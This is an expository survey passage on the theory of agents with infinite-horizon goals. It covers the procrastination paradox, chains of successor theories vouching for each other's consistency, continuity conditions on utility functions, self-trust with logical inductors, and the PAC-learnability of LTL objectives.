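Increasingly strong standards lie between bare consistency and full trust, and describing them takes two more kinds of statement. A Π2 statement has the form "for every n there is some m such that a checkable fact holds", as in "press infinitely often". A Σ2 statement has the form "there is some n such that for every m a checkable fact holds", as in "press only finitely often". Longer alternations of "for every" and "there is" give Π3, Σ3 and so on.

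A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πn statement. Łełyk and Walsh note that this is equivalent to proving no false Σn statement, and to proving no false Πn+1 statement. For example, suppose a theory proves that a press happens at some time, but none ever does. Then the theory contradicts the true Π1 statement "there is never a press", so it is not 1-consistent.

The table applies these results to the button, assuming that a program can check whether a press happens at a given step. Each row also covers the goals in the rows above it.

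| What each theory proves about the next | Goals this covers | Can a computable chain go on forever? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | Never press; press by step 10 | Yes |
| It is 1-consistent | Press at some time; press infinitely often | Yes |
| It is 2-consistent | Press only finitely often | No, if the theories are themselves 2-consistent |

Pakhomov and Walsh proved the last two results. Their proof for 2-consistency again removes the first theory, but this time it doesn't need PA to prove anything about the whole chain. "Every later theory proves that the next is 2-consistent" is a Π2 statement, because it says that for every link there is a proof. If this statement is true and T₀ is 2-consistent, then by definition T₀ is consistent with it. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent, so T₀ is consistent with the existence of such a chain starting at T₁. The contradiction with Gödel's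 theorem follows as before.

This argument fails for 1-consistency, because a 1-consistent theory only has to be consistent with true Π1 statements. It may wrongly rule out that the chain goes on forever. Pakhomov and Walsh use this freedom to build an endless chain. Their theory number n has an axiom with two parts:

- Some number p encodes a proof of a false Σ1 statement in IΣ₂, which is a fragment of PA.
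- Starting from a weak base theory, one can add p − n layers of 1-consistency, and the result is still 1-consistent.

The first part is false, since IΣ₂ is sound and no such p exists, but Pakhomov and Walsh prove that the axiom has no false Σ1 consequences. Theory n can also prove that p is larger than n by checking that no number up to n encodes a bad proof. So p − n is at least 1, and the theory can remove one layer, which leaves p − (n + 1) layers for its successor. Because no such p exists, the number of layers never reaches 0.

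Łełyk and Walsh construct a chain that does not rest on a falsehood. Each theory adds to a base theory only the claim that the next theory is 1-consistent, again with an escape clause. They prove that this claim is true at every link, so the theories are sound if the base theory is.

### Where the procrastination paradox fits

These chains seem to conflict with the procrastination paradox. Trust in 1-consistency covers the claim "a press happens at some time", and an endless computable chain of sound theories can provide this trust. Yet in Yudkowsky's 2013 argument, agents with this kind of trust all wait, and their theories all prove a falsehood. None of the papers above compares the two results, but one can infer from the proofs how they fit together.

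The conflict disappears because of what a press means in Yudkowsky's example. Agent n presses only if Tₙ contains no proof, of any length, that there will be a later press. A program cannot check this by looking at finitely many proofs. "Agent 8 presses" is therefore a Π1 statement, and "some later agent presses" is a Σ2 statement, although it looks like a Σ1 statement. Trusting it requires 2-consistency, the level at which Pakhomov and Walsh show that trustworthy chains cannot exist. The paradox also provides another proof of their theorem. If each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent, Yudkowsky's argument applies at every link. Every theory then proves the false Σ2 statement that some later agent presses, so none of the theories is 2-consistent.

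A real agent can't search for proofs forever. Suppose agent n checks all proofs up to some length L(n) and presses if the search fails. A program can now check whether any given agent presses, so "some later agent presses" is a Σ1 statement. If each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent, it also proves that some later agent presses. This time the conclusion is true, because 1-consistent theories prove no false Σ1 statements. But an agent presses only when its search fails, so at least one agent n must miss a proof that exists because the proof is longer than L(n).

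The long proofs are unavoidable. Let L(n) be any length limit that the base theory can prove to be computable for every n, such as a million lines or 2ⁿ lines. In any endless chain of 1-consistent theories that each prove the next 1-consistent, the proofs must exceed L(n) at infinitely many links. "Every link has a proof" is a Π2 statement, but "every link n has a proof of length at most L(n)" is Π1, because a program can check each link by trying all proofs up to that length. A 1-consistent theory is consistent with every true Π1 statement, so if the proofs all stayed within the limit, the argument against 2-consistent chains would rule out this chain too.

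Proofs in Pakhomov and Walsh's chain are long because showing that p is larger than n requires checking every candidate proof up to n. Whenever one of these candidates proves a Σ1 statement, such as "this program eventually stops", the theory has to confirm the statement separately, perhaps by running the program until it stops. That may take far longer than reading the original proof. Fallenstein's theories require much less work, because Tₙ only has to check whether the single number n encodes a contradiction in ZFC. This work grows with the number of digits in n and remains manageable for a long time.

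This difference between the two kinds of goal is substantial for an agent with limited time. With a safety goal, it can approve successors using a modest amount of time per step. With an eventuality goal, every approval is possible in principle, but some searches will fail under any fixed schedule of search times. If the default action is to press the button, a failed search still achieves the goal, much as the Löbian obstacle does for an agent that uses ZFC, but it doesn't help if the default is to do nothing.

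### Chains that no program can list

After Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem, Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov each asked whether there could be an endless sequence of theories, each proving the 2-consistency of the next, if the sequence were too complex for a program to list. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how the theories refer to one another.

A formula can specify the chain by defining the axioms of each theory directly. An endless chain for 2-consistency then exists with a Π1 formula, over a somewhat stronger base theory, but not with a Σ1 formula. The formula can instead pick out, for each n, a program that lists the axioms of theory n. In that case a Π2 formula is enough, but a Σ2 formula is not. The required complexity rises with the level of consistency.

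In both of these positive results, a theory vouches for its successor only under a description, as in "whichever program the formula picks out lists the axioms of a 2-consistent theory". Łełyk and Walsh also consider chains in which each theory must vouch for the actual program. They show that no Σ2 formula can define such a chain for 2-consistency if each theory also proves that the formula picks out some next program. An AI that inspects its successor's source code deals with an actual program, so the more complex chains probably offer it little help.

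Pakhomov and Walsh consider a stronger kind of trust, in Π¹₁ statements, which have the form "for every set of whole numbers, an arithmetical fact holds". They prove that if the theories contain a modest amount of set-based arithmetic and prove no false Π¹₁ statements, no endless chain exists, computable or not. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), a survey of this research, explains that one can therefore assign each such theory a rank that falls at every link, as in the countdown from T₇ to T₀.

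## 2014 to 2025: proposals to restrict utility over infinite histories

In the same years, some researchers proposed restricting an agent's utility function, in addition to the limits that endless chains of successors place on what it may trust. Fallenstein suggested allowing only continuous utilities, in response to the reflective-oracle version of the procrastination paradox. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed the weaker requirement of upper semicontinuity in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. Both requirements rule out the any-time utility for the button, but they give the agent different guarantees and exclude different goals.

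### Why upper semicontinuity guarantees a best policy

An upper semicontinuous utility always has a best history, but an agent in an uncertain world cannot pick a history. It picks a policy, whose value is an average over many histories. A best policy still exists if the utility is bounded and there are finitely many possible actions and observations. The proof solves a series of finite problems that overestimate the true one less and less:

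1. Let Cₜ be the ceiling after t steps. It never rises as t grows, and by upper semicontinuity it converges to the utility of the history.
2. For a policy π, let V(π) be its expected utility and let Vₜ(π) be the expected value of Cₜ. Then Vₜ(π) never rises as t grows, and it converges to V(π) because the utility is bounded.
3. For each t, let πₜ be a policy with the highest possible Vₜ. Such a policy exists because there are only finitely many ways to respond during the first t steps, and randomising cannot beat the best of them.
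4. Let s be the least upper bound on V(π) over all policies. Every policy π satisfies V(π) ≤ Vₜ(π) ≤ Vₜ(πₜ), so Vₜ(πₜ) is at least s.
5. By compactness, some policy π* agrees with infinitely many of the πₜ for any given number of steps k. Take one of these with t ≥ k. Then Vₖ(π*) = Vₖ(πₜ) ≥ Vₜ(πₜ) ≥ s.
6. This is true for every k, and Vₖ(π*) converges to V(π*). So V(π*) is at least s, and π* is a best policy.

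The proof fails for the later-is-better utility because step 1 requires the ceiling to converge to the utility, and here it does not. The ceiling stays at 1 while the agent waits, so "wait for t steps" solves the finite problem for every t. But these policies converge to never pressing, which is worth 0.

The agent also needs a finite number of options. Suppose it names a positive whole number n at step 1 and receives utility 1 − 1/n. This utility depends only on the first step, so it is continuous, but no choice is best because a larger n always gives more.

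Wyeth and Hutter use a compactness argument to show that their generalised AIXI has an optimal policy for every continuous utility. The proof above needs only half of continuity. The economist David Kreps had already separated the two halves in *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Critera, I* (1977), which extends the gamblers' forward and reverse tests to arbitrary utilities over sequences of states.

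### What full continuity adds

A best policy may exist even if no finite plan comes close to its utility. Under the never-press utility, an agent that plans perfectly for a million steps and carelessly afterwards may press the button later and get 0.

Continuity prevents this by making late steps unimportant. Suppose that the reward at each step is between 0 and 0.01 and that the discount factor is 0.99, so the total is at most 1. The discounted rewards after step n then add up to at most 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 0.01 at n = 459. If an agent plans optimally for 459 steps as if all later rewards were 0, its expected utility will be within 0.01 of the best possible, whatever it does afterwards.

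Each halving of the margin adds only about 69 steps to this horizon. A more patient agent has to look further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.999 and rewards rescaled to keep the same maximum total, it has to look 4,603 steps ahead for a margin of 0.01.

Other continuous utilities can have much longer horizons. Suppose that rewards are between 0 and 1 and that the reward at step t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)). These weights also add up to 1, but the weight remaining after n steps is 1/(n + 1). It takes 100 steps to get below 0.01 and 10,000 to get below 0.0001, while the discount factor of 0.99 gets below 0.0001 in 917. Continuity guarantees that a horizon exists for every margin, but the agent may not have the computing power to plan that far.

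### Whether these restrictions remove misplaced trust

Kosoy attributed the procrastination paradox to the any-time utility's drop from 1 to 0 in the limit, which upper semicontinuity forbids. Kosoy claimed that requiring upper semicontinuity resolves the paradox in the precise sense of Yudkowsky's 2013 note, but omitted the proof because it was too long for the post.

Upper semicontinuity removes one cause of endless deferral, the lack of a best plan. It also makes the gamblers' forward test valid, so ties between waiting and acting are harmless. If pressing and waiting tie forever, never pressing must be just as good as pressing.

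Misplaced trust in a successor is harder, because it involves the agent's beliefs as well as its utility. Consider a chain of agents who all wait at the button:

1. Each agent has an estimate of what its situation is worth. An agent that waits expects to get whatever its successor will get, so if their estimates agree, the whole chain shares a single estimate, b.
2. Each agent prefers waiting or is indifferent, so b is at least as high as the value of pressing at any step.
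3. Suppose that no agent's estimate exceeds the ceiling. Under the any-time utility, the ceiling is always 1, so all the agents can believe that b = 1 although the button never gets pressed.
4. Under an upper semicontinuous utility, the ceiling converges to the value of never pressing, so b cannot exceed that value. By step 2, never pressing is then at least as good as pressing at any step, and the agents lose nothing by waiting.

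Under the sooner-is-better utility, the first agent presses immediately. Pressing now is worth 0.9 and waiting one step is worth at most 0.81, so the agent prefers to press however much it trusts later agents.

This argument supports a limited version of Kosoy's claim. It assumes that the agents' estimates agree from one step to the next and stay below the ceiling, and no restriction on utility can ensure this. An agent whose theory is inconsistent can "prove" that waiting is worth more than 0.9, so it may wait forever even under the sooner-is-better utility.

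Upper semicontinuity makes it easier to justify trust. If a program can compute a history and the upper bounds on its utility, then "this history is worth at least v" is a Π1 statement, because a single upper bound below v would refute it. An agent can therefore rely on such a promise from its successor if it trusts that the successor's theory is consistent. Comparing two infinite histories, as one can with discounted sums, also requires lower bounds and therefore full continuity.

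| Requirement on a bounded utility | Is there always a best policy? | Can preserving the best attainable utility still lead to a loss? | Can a finite plan always come close to the best? | Button goals it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | No | None |
| Upper semicontinuity | Yes | No | No | Press at some time |
| Continuity | Yes | No | Yes | Press at some time; never press |

The table assumes finitely many actions and observations, and the excluded goals are the all-or-nothing versions.

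### Is an endless future worth more than a very long one?

Taylor, who relayed Fallenstein's suggestion, thought continuity would probably make it possible to prove that agents with reflective oracles act optimally. But Taylor was unsure whether we should want a continuous utility, which would imply that there is some length of time after which a wonderful civilisation could die out and still be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely.

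Continuity requires the answer to be yes. In the example with a discount factor of 0.99, a civilisation that earns the highest reward at every step and ends after step 459 is worth more than 0.99, while one that lasts forever is worth 1. Many people would reject this comparison even if they accept that an agent needs some way to plan.

Upper semicontinuity avoids the problem because it allows utility to jump upwards in the limit. In a comment, Kosoy gave the example of a person for whom T years of life are worth 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a fixed number of years, while endless life is worth 2. If τ is 100, 500 years are worth 0.993 and 1,000 years are worth 0.99995. No finite life is worth more than 1, so endless life is worth at least 1 more than any finite life.

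Such a person would take large risks for the bonus. They would prefer a coin toss between endless life and immediate death, worth 1 on average, to a guaranteed 500 years. They could also never stop protecting the bonus, however long they had lived.

An upper semicontinuous utility can express Taylor's concern about survival, but not the same concern about an achievement with no deadline. For example, someone who thinks it very important that humanity eventually settles another star system, however late, has a goal of the same form as the any-time goal for the button.

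Kosoy also argues that discounting need not make an agent neglect the distant future. The agent in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* considers every possible universe, each represented by an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. It uses the Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to sequences that short programs can produce. For any possible sequence, the sequence that starts at its millionth step is also possible, and its program needs only a little extra code to skip the earlier steps. The far future of one universe is therefore the beginning of another, where the agent hardly discounts it.

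As a result, the agent can give considerable weight to a remote step whose number has a short description, such as step 10¹⁰⁰. Kosoy thinks the effective discount falls more slowly than any computable discount with a finite total. A commenter saw no reason to care more about such a step than about a similarly remote one whose number takes longer to describe. The objection seems right as a point about values, since the extra weight comes from the choice of prior and not from anything that happens at that step.

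Kosoy requires utility to be bounded because of the same prior. Each extra bit in a program halves the program's probability, but an unbounded computable utility can grow faster than any computable function of the program's length, so its average under the prior almost always diverges.

### Goals defined by survival

In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers make survival the whole goal instead of a bonus added to a utility function. To avoid choosing an arbitrary planning horizon, they designate certain states as "repellors" and score an agent by its probability of avoiding them forever. They call this probability "liveness", although in Lamport's terms never entering a bad state is a safety goal.

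Their example is an insurance company that starts with capital of 1 and receives premiums of 0.2 per unit of time. Claims arrive every 2 units of time on average and have an average size of 0.2. The company is ruined if its capital falls below 0. If the times between claims and the claim sizes are exponentially distributed, the probability that the company is ever ruined is 0.5 × e^(−2.5), or about 4%. If premiums were 0.1, they would just match the average claims and ruin would be certain.

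The probability of surviving forever can be positive because reserves tend to grow, which makes ruin less likely over time. In the same example, with starting capital of 2, the chance of ruin is 0.3%.

Comparing policies over a fixed horizon can rank them wrongly. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated two companies with the same premiums and claims, one holding cash and the other investing in an index of German shares. The company holding cash did better at first but was ruined in month 273, while the one holding shares survived all 302 months. Both would have passed a 20-year test. This was a single run using share prices from 1990 to 2015, so it illustrates the danger of a short horizon but isn't evidence that shares are safer.

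If an agent has finitely many actions and observations, some policy maximizes its chance of avoiding the repellors, because avoiding them is an upper semicontinuous goal. But an agent that aims only to survive has no reason to press a button unless pressing it helps it survive. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore propose negative goals as a complement to positive ones.

### Histories that stop

A history may also end, for instance because something destroys the agent. This possibility arises in AIXI because some of the programs it uses to predict the world stop producing predictions. Wyeth and Hutter consider two interpretations of the missing predictions. One treats them as a chance of death, so the utility function has to assign values to finite histories. The other treats them as ignorance about what happens next, and the agent assumes the worst possible continuation.

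How the agent values a history that ends can change which policy is better. In one of their examples, the agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Choosing 2 also has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Always choosing 1 gives a weighted total of 1. If the agent counts rewards after the end as 0, always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3. If it assumes the worst continuation instead, it counts each of those rewards as 1, the lowest possible, and always choosing 2 is worth 4/3.

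The two interpretations agree for discounted sums of nonnegative rewards if 0 is a possible reward, since the worst continuation then adds 0 to the sum. Kosoy had considered the same worst-case rule for upper semicontinuous utilities but found it unattractive because it makes the end of the universe as bad as the universe turning into a hell.

Taylor's doubt applies to the first interpretation. When histories can end, Wyeth and Hutter's definition of continuity also covers the finite ones. As n grows, the utility of a life that stops after n steps must approach the utility of the same life continuing forever. Kosoy's bonus for endless life is upper semicontinuous but violates this condition.

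### How far an agent can learn to trust itself

Continuity has another use in a theorem by Sam Eisenstat about agents that reason with logical inductors (also called Garrabrant inductors). A logical inductor sets its probabilities like prices in a market where programs bet on mathematical statements, adjusting them so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses.

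Eisenstat's agent chooses action 0 or 1 at each step, always taking the one with the higher expected utility. A known, computable and continuous function gives the utility of every infinite sequence of actions. The theorem concerns whether the agent would prefer to let another program, B, make its next few choices.

Late choices barely affect a continuous utility, so the difference between good and bad choices shrinks to 0 in any case. Any answer would therefore be almost trivial without an adjustment, so the theorem rescales the utility at each step by a bound on how much it can still vary. In the earlier discounting example, less than 0.01 of the utility is still undecided after step 459. A loss of 0.005 at that point is tiny on the original scale but about half of what remains after rescaling.

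With this scale, Eisenstat proved that for any fixed number of steps c, the agent eventually expects its own choices to be at least as good as B's for the next c steps, with an error that shrinks to 0. The proof extends trust one step at a time:

1. The agent's own next action is at least as good as B's, because the agent takes the action that it rates higher.
2. The agent expects that after B has made one choice, its own next choice would again be at least as good as B's. Letting B make two choices is therefore no better than letting it make one.
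3. The same reasoning extends to three steps, four steps and so on up to c.

Step 2 needs a strong assumption. The agent must learn that "whatever I choose" is worth as much as the specific action it will choose, even if some of its recent actions had been different. There are 2ᶜ possible versions of the last c actions, so 1,024 estimates must become accurate when c = 10, and more than a million when c = 20.

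For a fixed c, the agent can wait until all of these estimates are good enough. If c grew over time, the agent would keep needing new estimates before the old ones had settled, and they might never all be accurate at once. The agent could then trust itself over every short stretch but doubt that it would finish a long plan, and so never start the plan even if it knew that following it through would achieve the goal.

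The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agent may take to trust itself, which matters if the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, only about 0.00004 of the total weight remains after 1,000 steps. If the agent starts to trust itself only after that, its trust may be accurate on the rescaled utility but make almost no difference to the original utility.

The agent must also be able to work out program B's choices efficiently in advance, which excludes programs that depend on the inductor's own future probabilities. Most programs that an agent might want to turn itself into would be at least as complicated as the agent, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The assumption behind step 2 also fails in a hostile environment that predicts the agent's action and penalises only that action. The agent then expects 0 from "whatever I choose" but 1/2 from each specific action.

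Demski and colleagues avoid the problem of waiting for accurate estimates by relying on the agent's initial beliefs. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. The simplest version chooses a whole policy at once. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, then for every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

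This proof assumes that a best policy exists, which upper semicontinuity would guarantee, but it does not mention continuity. Under the any-time utility, an agent of this type would press the button, because every best policy includes a press. However, Demski and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a powerful agent to work out its responses to everything in advance. Planning this way also involves little trust, since a single decision settles all the others.

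In their second version, the agent chooses each response separately, so it has to reason about choices it has not yet made. The proof allows each self-modification to change only one other response. It also requires the agent to know how good its best future choice will be without knowing what that choice is, which they compare to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it. Even then, the theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so it does not break the tie at the button if the agent is certain that it will press later.

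Demski and colleagues expect agents that learn to still face some limits. An agent cannot find out how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it has not yet seen all the consequences. Eisenstat's restriction to c steps is an example of this limit.

### The dispute over computable utility

All these restrictions exclude the plain goal of pressing the button at some time. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) treats this as a possible reason to reject them. He argues against the view that a rational agent has a computable utility function over complete descriptions of the world. A utility function is computable in this sense if a program can approximate the utility of any history to within any chosen margin, and always stops after reading a finite part of the history.

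In Demski's example, pressing the button is worth 10 whenever it happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. If a program reads a history in which the button is never pressed and stops after m steps, it must give the same answer for a history in which the first press comes at step m + 1. That answer can't be close to both −10 and 10, so no program can compute this utility.

The same reasoning shows that every computable utility is continuous. Frank_R, a commenter, doubted this and proposed a counterexample with sequences of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. A sequence containing a 2 is worth 3/4, and any other sequence is worth a number encoded by its zeros and ones, with all zeros worth 0. Kosoy replied that this utility is not computable. A program that stops after reading m zeros gives the same output whether the remaining symbols are all zeros, making the sequence worth 0, or a 2 appears later,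 making it worth 3/4. Frank_R agreed and wrote out a proof of the original claim.

The result requires approximation from both sides. The any-time utility is not continuous, but a program can approximate it from below by printing 0 until it reads a press and 1 from then on. Wyeth and Hutter state that a utility is continuous if a program can approximate it from below, but this claim is too strong under their own two-sided definition.

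The converse is false as well, since some continuous utilities are not computable. For example, let a press at step n add 1/2ⁿ to the utility if the nth computer program eventually stops. Late presses barely change the total, so this utility is continuous, but computing it would require solving the halting problem. Demski's button goal is not computable for a different reason, because even a machine with unlimited computing power could not evaluate it from a finite part of the history.

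Demski proposes dropping the utility function over complete histories and working with expectations about events instead. The agent needs only a probability that it will ever press, which it updates as time passes. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 of first pressing at step 1, 1/8 at step 2, 1/16 at step 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. After one wait, its probability of ever pressing falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and after three waits it is 1/9. Each update is easy to compute, although the utility is not. The agent would press immediately, because pressing makes success certain.

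In a review, Kosoy objected that such expectations are often impossible to compute. For example, the button might be pressed at step n if a randomly chosen computer program stops after exactly n steps. A computer can easily simulate this process step by step. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program stops, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. The expected utility can therefore be uncomputable even when the beliefs about each step are computable.

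Demski would use a logical inductor, which only needs estimates that are hard to exploit, not exact probabilities. He acknowledges that this doesn't solve the problem of deferral. If waiting has some real benefit, the agent may wait forever while continuing to believe that it will stop, because a logical inductor's beliefs can be coherent at every step without converging to the truth that an endless process never ends.

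Kosoy also questioned whether anyone needs discontinuous utilities, calling them "strange and poorly motivated". They may have no optimal policy, and researchers do not yet fully understand even the computable case. Demski included them because people may have such preferences, and a theory that excludes them could misrepresent what people want. He hoped to replace the guarantee of an optimal policy with a limit on how much the agent loses, but had not worked out such a result.

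He later explained that the computability requirement was not essential to the view he was attacking. He had combined it with the points that agents can have beliefs about events without complete descriptions of the world, and can assign utility to events in the same way. These two points do not depend on the button, so someone can accept both and still require utility to be continuous.

For preferences about the button, Demski suggests relying on human judgement. If people see an agent that keeps waiting and tell it to press now, the agent should treat its waiting as a mistake. This would work much like a deadline, except that nobody has to set the date in advance. It depends on someone noticing the delay and objecting.

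## 2019 to 2026: which infinite-horizon goals can be learned

Most of the agents so far knew how their surroundings would respond to each action. In reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn this by trying actions. The standard model is the one that value iteration uses, with finitely many states and actions and a fixed probability for each transition, but the agent doesn't know the probabilities. It can only take a step and observe the next state, or return to the starting state. Each step gives it one sample, and after some number of samples it has to settle on a policy.

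Programmers usually specify what they want through rewards, but they can easily choose rewards that encourage the wrong behaviour. Many researchers have therefore turned to linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of "always" and "eventually" that program verifiers use. In LTL, balancing a pole on a cart becomes "always upright", driving a car up a hill becomes "eventually at the top", and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there becomes "eventually always upright". The agent tries to maximise the probability that its history meets the goal.

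The usual standard for a learning algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The user picks a margin ε and a tolerable risk δ. An algorithm meets the standard if, in every environment of a given size, it needs at most N samples to find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ, the goal, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for example, the user can calculate in advance how long to train the agent. They can then be 99% sure that its chance of success is within 5 percentage points of the best possible. Algorithms that meet this standard exist for discounted rewards and for rewards over a fixed number of steps.

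### How one small probability defeats every sample size

Suppose an agent wants to eventually open a stuck door. Each push opens the door with an unknown probability p. The agent can also use a crowbar once, which opens the door with probability 1/2 and otherwise jams it forever.

Another agent wants its machine never to break. The machine breaks with an unknown probability p at each step. The agent can replace it once with a machine that never wears out, but the replacement breaks during installation with probability 1/2.

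| Goal and policy | Chance of success if p = 0 | Chance of success if p is above 0 | Chance of success with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door at some time, by pushing forever | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Never have a breakdown, by keeping the old machine | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The best policy is to push the door forever if p is above 0, however small, and to use the crowbar if p is 0. Suppose the agent pushes 10,000 times and the door stays shut. This is certain to happen if p is 0, but it also has a 99% chance of happening if p is one in a million. A million pushes would help distinguish that value of p from 0, but would not help if p were one in a billion. Pushing for a while and then using the crowbar doesn't solve the problem either, because it succeeds only slightly more than half the time if p is tiny.

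The agent has the same problem with the machine, but with the values reversed. Even after the machine has run for 10,000 steps without breaking, the agent can't tell whether to keep it or replace it.

Safety goals therefore lose the advantage they had in earlier sections. Choosing well at each step is enough for a safety goal if the agent knows the value of each choice, but here it has only estimates, and a tiny error in p can change a choice's value from 1 to 0. Any breakdown happens at a finite step, but the agent has no bound on how late that step may be.

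In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved that no algorithm meets the PAC standard for all safety goals, and noted that a similar proof works for reaching a target. They attributed this to a lack of robustness. A goal is robust if a policy that is best under slightly wrong probabilities is still nearly best under the right ones. Changing p from 0 to one in a million lowers the old machine's chance of lasting forever from 1 to 0, but lowers its chance of lasting 100 steps only to 0.9999.

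### Why only goals with a fixed deadline qualify

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, independently found that an LTL goal meets the standard exactly when it is "finitary", meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps always determine whether the goal is achieved. "Press by step 10" is finitary, but "press at some time" and "never press" are not.

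Their main example shows that the problem remains even if the agent knows that p is not 0. An agent is in a room with two levers. Each pull of one lever leads to the goal with probability p, and each pull of the other leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which lever is which, so there are two possible worlds.

1. Until a pull takes the agent out of the room, the two worlds look identical.
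2. Under any policy, the agent eventually leaves the room. The pull that takes it out leads to the goal in one world and to the trap in the other, so the policy's chances of success in the two worlds add up to 1. The best policy in each world succeeds with probability 1, so no policy can be within ε of the best in both worlds if ε is below 1/2.
3. An algorithm that has seen no exit therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of choosing a good policy in at least one of the worlds.
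4. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The algorithm's risk of failure in that world is at least half of this, which must not exceed δ. So N must be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 16 samples if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No single N is enough for every p. The goal "never enter the trap" requires the same numbers of samples, because the agent avoids the trap exactly when it reaches the goal.

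Yang and colleagues extend the proof to other goals by looking for a loop that an agent can leave after any number of rounds and get the opposite result from staying forever. For "press infinitely often", pressing forever succeeds, but pressing any finite number of times and then stopping fails. They prove that every LTL goal without a fixed deadline has such a loop, and they build an environment in which an unknown p determines how the agent leaves it. In the background section's terms, the goal is discontinuous at the history that stays in the loop forever.

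Goals with a fixed deadline are learnable because software can translate them into a finite automaton that tracks the agent's progress and gives a reward of 1 for success. An existing algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps then finds a good policy. Learning can still take many samples. The bound on their number grows with up to the fourth power of the deadline, so doubling the deadline can multiply the bound by 16, and a goal with Lamport's deadline of a billion years would be learnable only in theory.

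Yang and colleagues also tested 15 algorithms, which combined five ways of turning LTL goals into rewards with three standard learning methods. In the two-lever environment, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and measured how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best. The number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. A second test, in a grid world, led to the same conclusion. These tests add little to the proof beyond showing that the problem already affects existing algorithms at ordinary probabilities like one in a thousand.

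### How continuity supplies the missing bound

An all-or-nothing goal has a fixed deadline exactly when its utility is continuous, so the 2021 result means that an LTL goal is learnable exactly when it is continuous. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang and colleagues extended one direction of this to numerical utilities by proving that every continuous utility is learnable. The proof turns the utility into one with a deadline:

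1. By continuity, the first H steps of a history determine its utility to within ε/3, for some fixed H.
2. Give each history the utility of a history that starts with the same H steps and then repeats one fixed state and action forever. This changes no utility by more than ε/3.
3. The new utility depends only on the first H steps, so an existing algorithm can find a policy within ε/3 of the best for it.
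4. Under the original utility, this policy is within ε of the best. The change of utility can lower the policy's value by ε/3 and raise the best possible value by ε/3, and the learning error adds another ε/3.

The number of samples depends on H, which comes from the utility, not the environment. The stuck door shows why this helps. Suppose opening it at step n is worth 0.99ⁿ. Pushing forever is then worth about 0.5 if p is 0.01, about 0.01 if p is 0.0001, and about 0.0001 if p is one in a million. The value now falls smoothly to 0 as p does, so an agent that mistakes a tiny p for 0 loses almost nothing.

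The goal of never having a breakdown is upper semicontinuous, so a best policy exists, but no fixed number of samples is enough for an agent to learn it. Besides upper semicontinuity, learning requires the lower bound on the utility to converge, so that late events matter little in either direction.

If a program can compute the utility, an algorithm can also find H. It runs the program on every prefix of length 1, then every prefix of length 2, and so on, until it reaches a length at which the program gives a close enough answer on every prefix without reading further. By compactness, this search ends.

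The general method is far too slow for practical use because it treats every prefix as a separate state. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 20 possible state-action pairs at each step, and so about 10 trillion prefixes of length 10. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether a finite bound exists, so they did not require it to be small.

A numerical utility can also be learnable without being continuous. Suppose that every history is worth 1 except for the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, which is worth 0. This utility is discontinuous, but in an environment with finitely many states, a policy that looks only at the current state produces that exact sequence with probability 0. Every such policy therefore earns the maximum of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues know of no utility like this in the literature.

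### Knowing more about the environment

The impossibility proofs rely on p being arbitrarily small, so an agent can avoid the problem if it knows a lower bound on p. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) assumes that the agent knows a number β above 0 such that every possible transition has a probability of at least β.

Suppose β is 0.01 and the door has stayed shut for 688 pushes. If the door could open, the chance of that many failures would be less than 0.1%, so the agent can conclude with little risk that pushing will never work. If β were one in a million, it would need about 6.9 million pushes. Someone has to supply β, and if the true probability is lower, the guarantee no longer holds and the agent may not be able to tell from its samples. Engineers can more reasonably assume a value of β for a system they designed than for an unfamiliar environment.

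An earlier algorithm, from Fu and Topcu's *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014), instead needs to know which transitions have a probability above 0, according to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023). That knowledge would settle the examples of the door and the machine at once.

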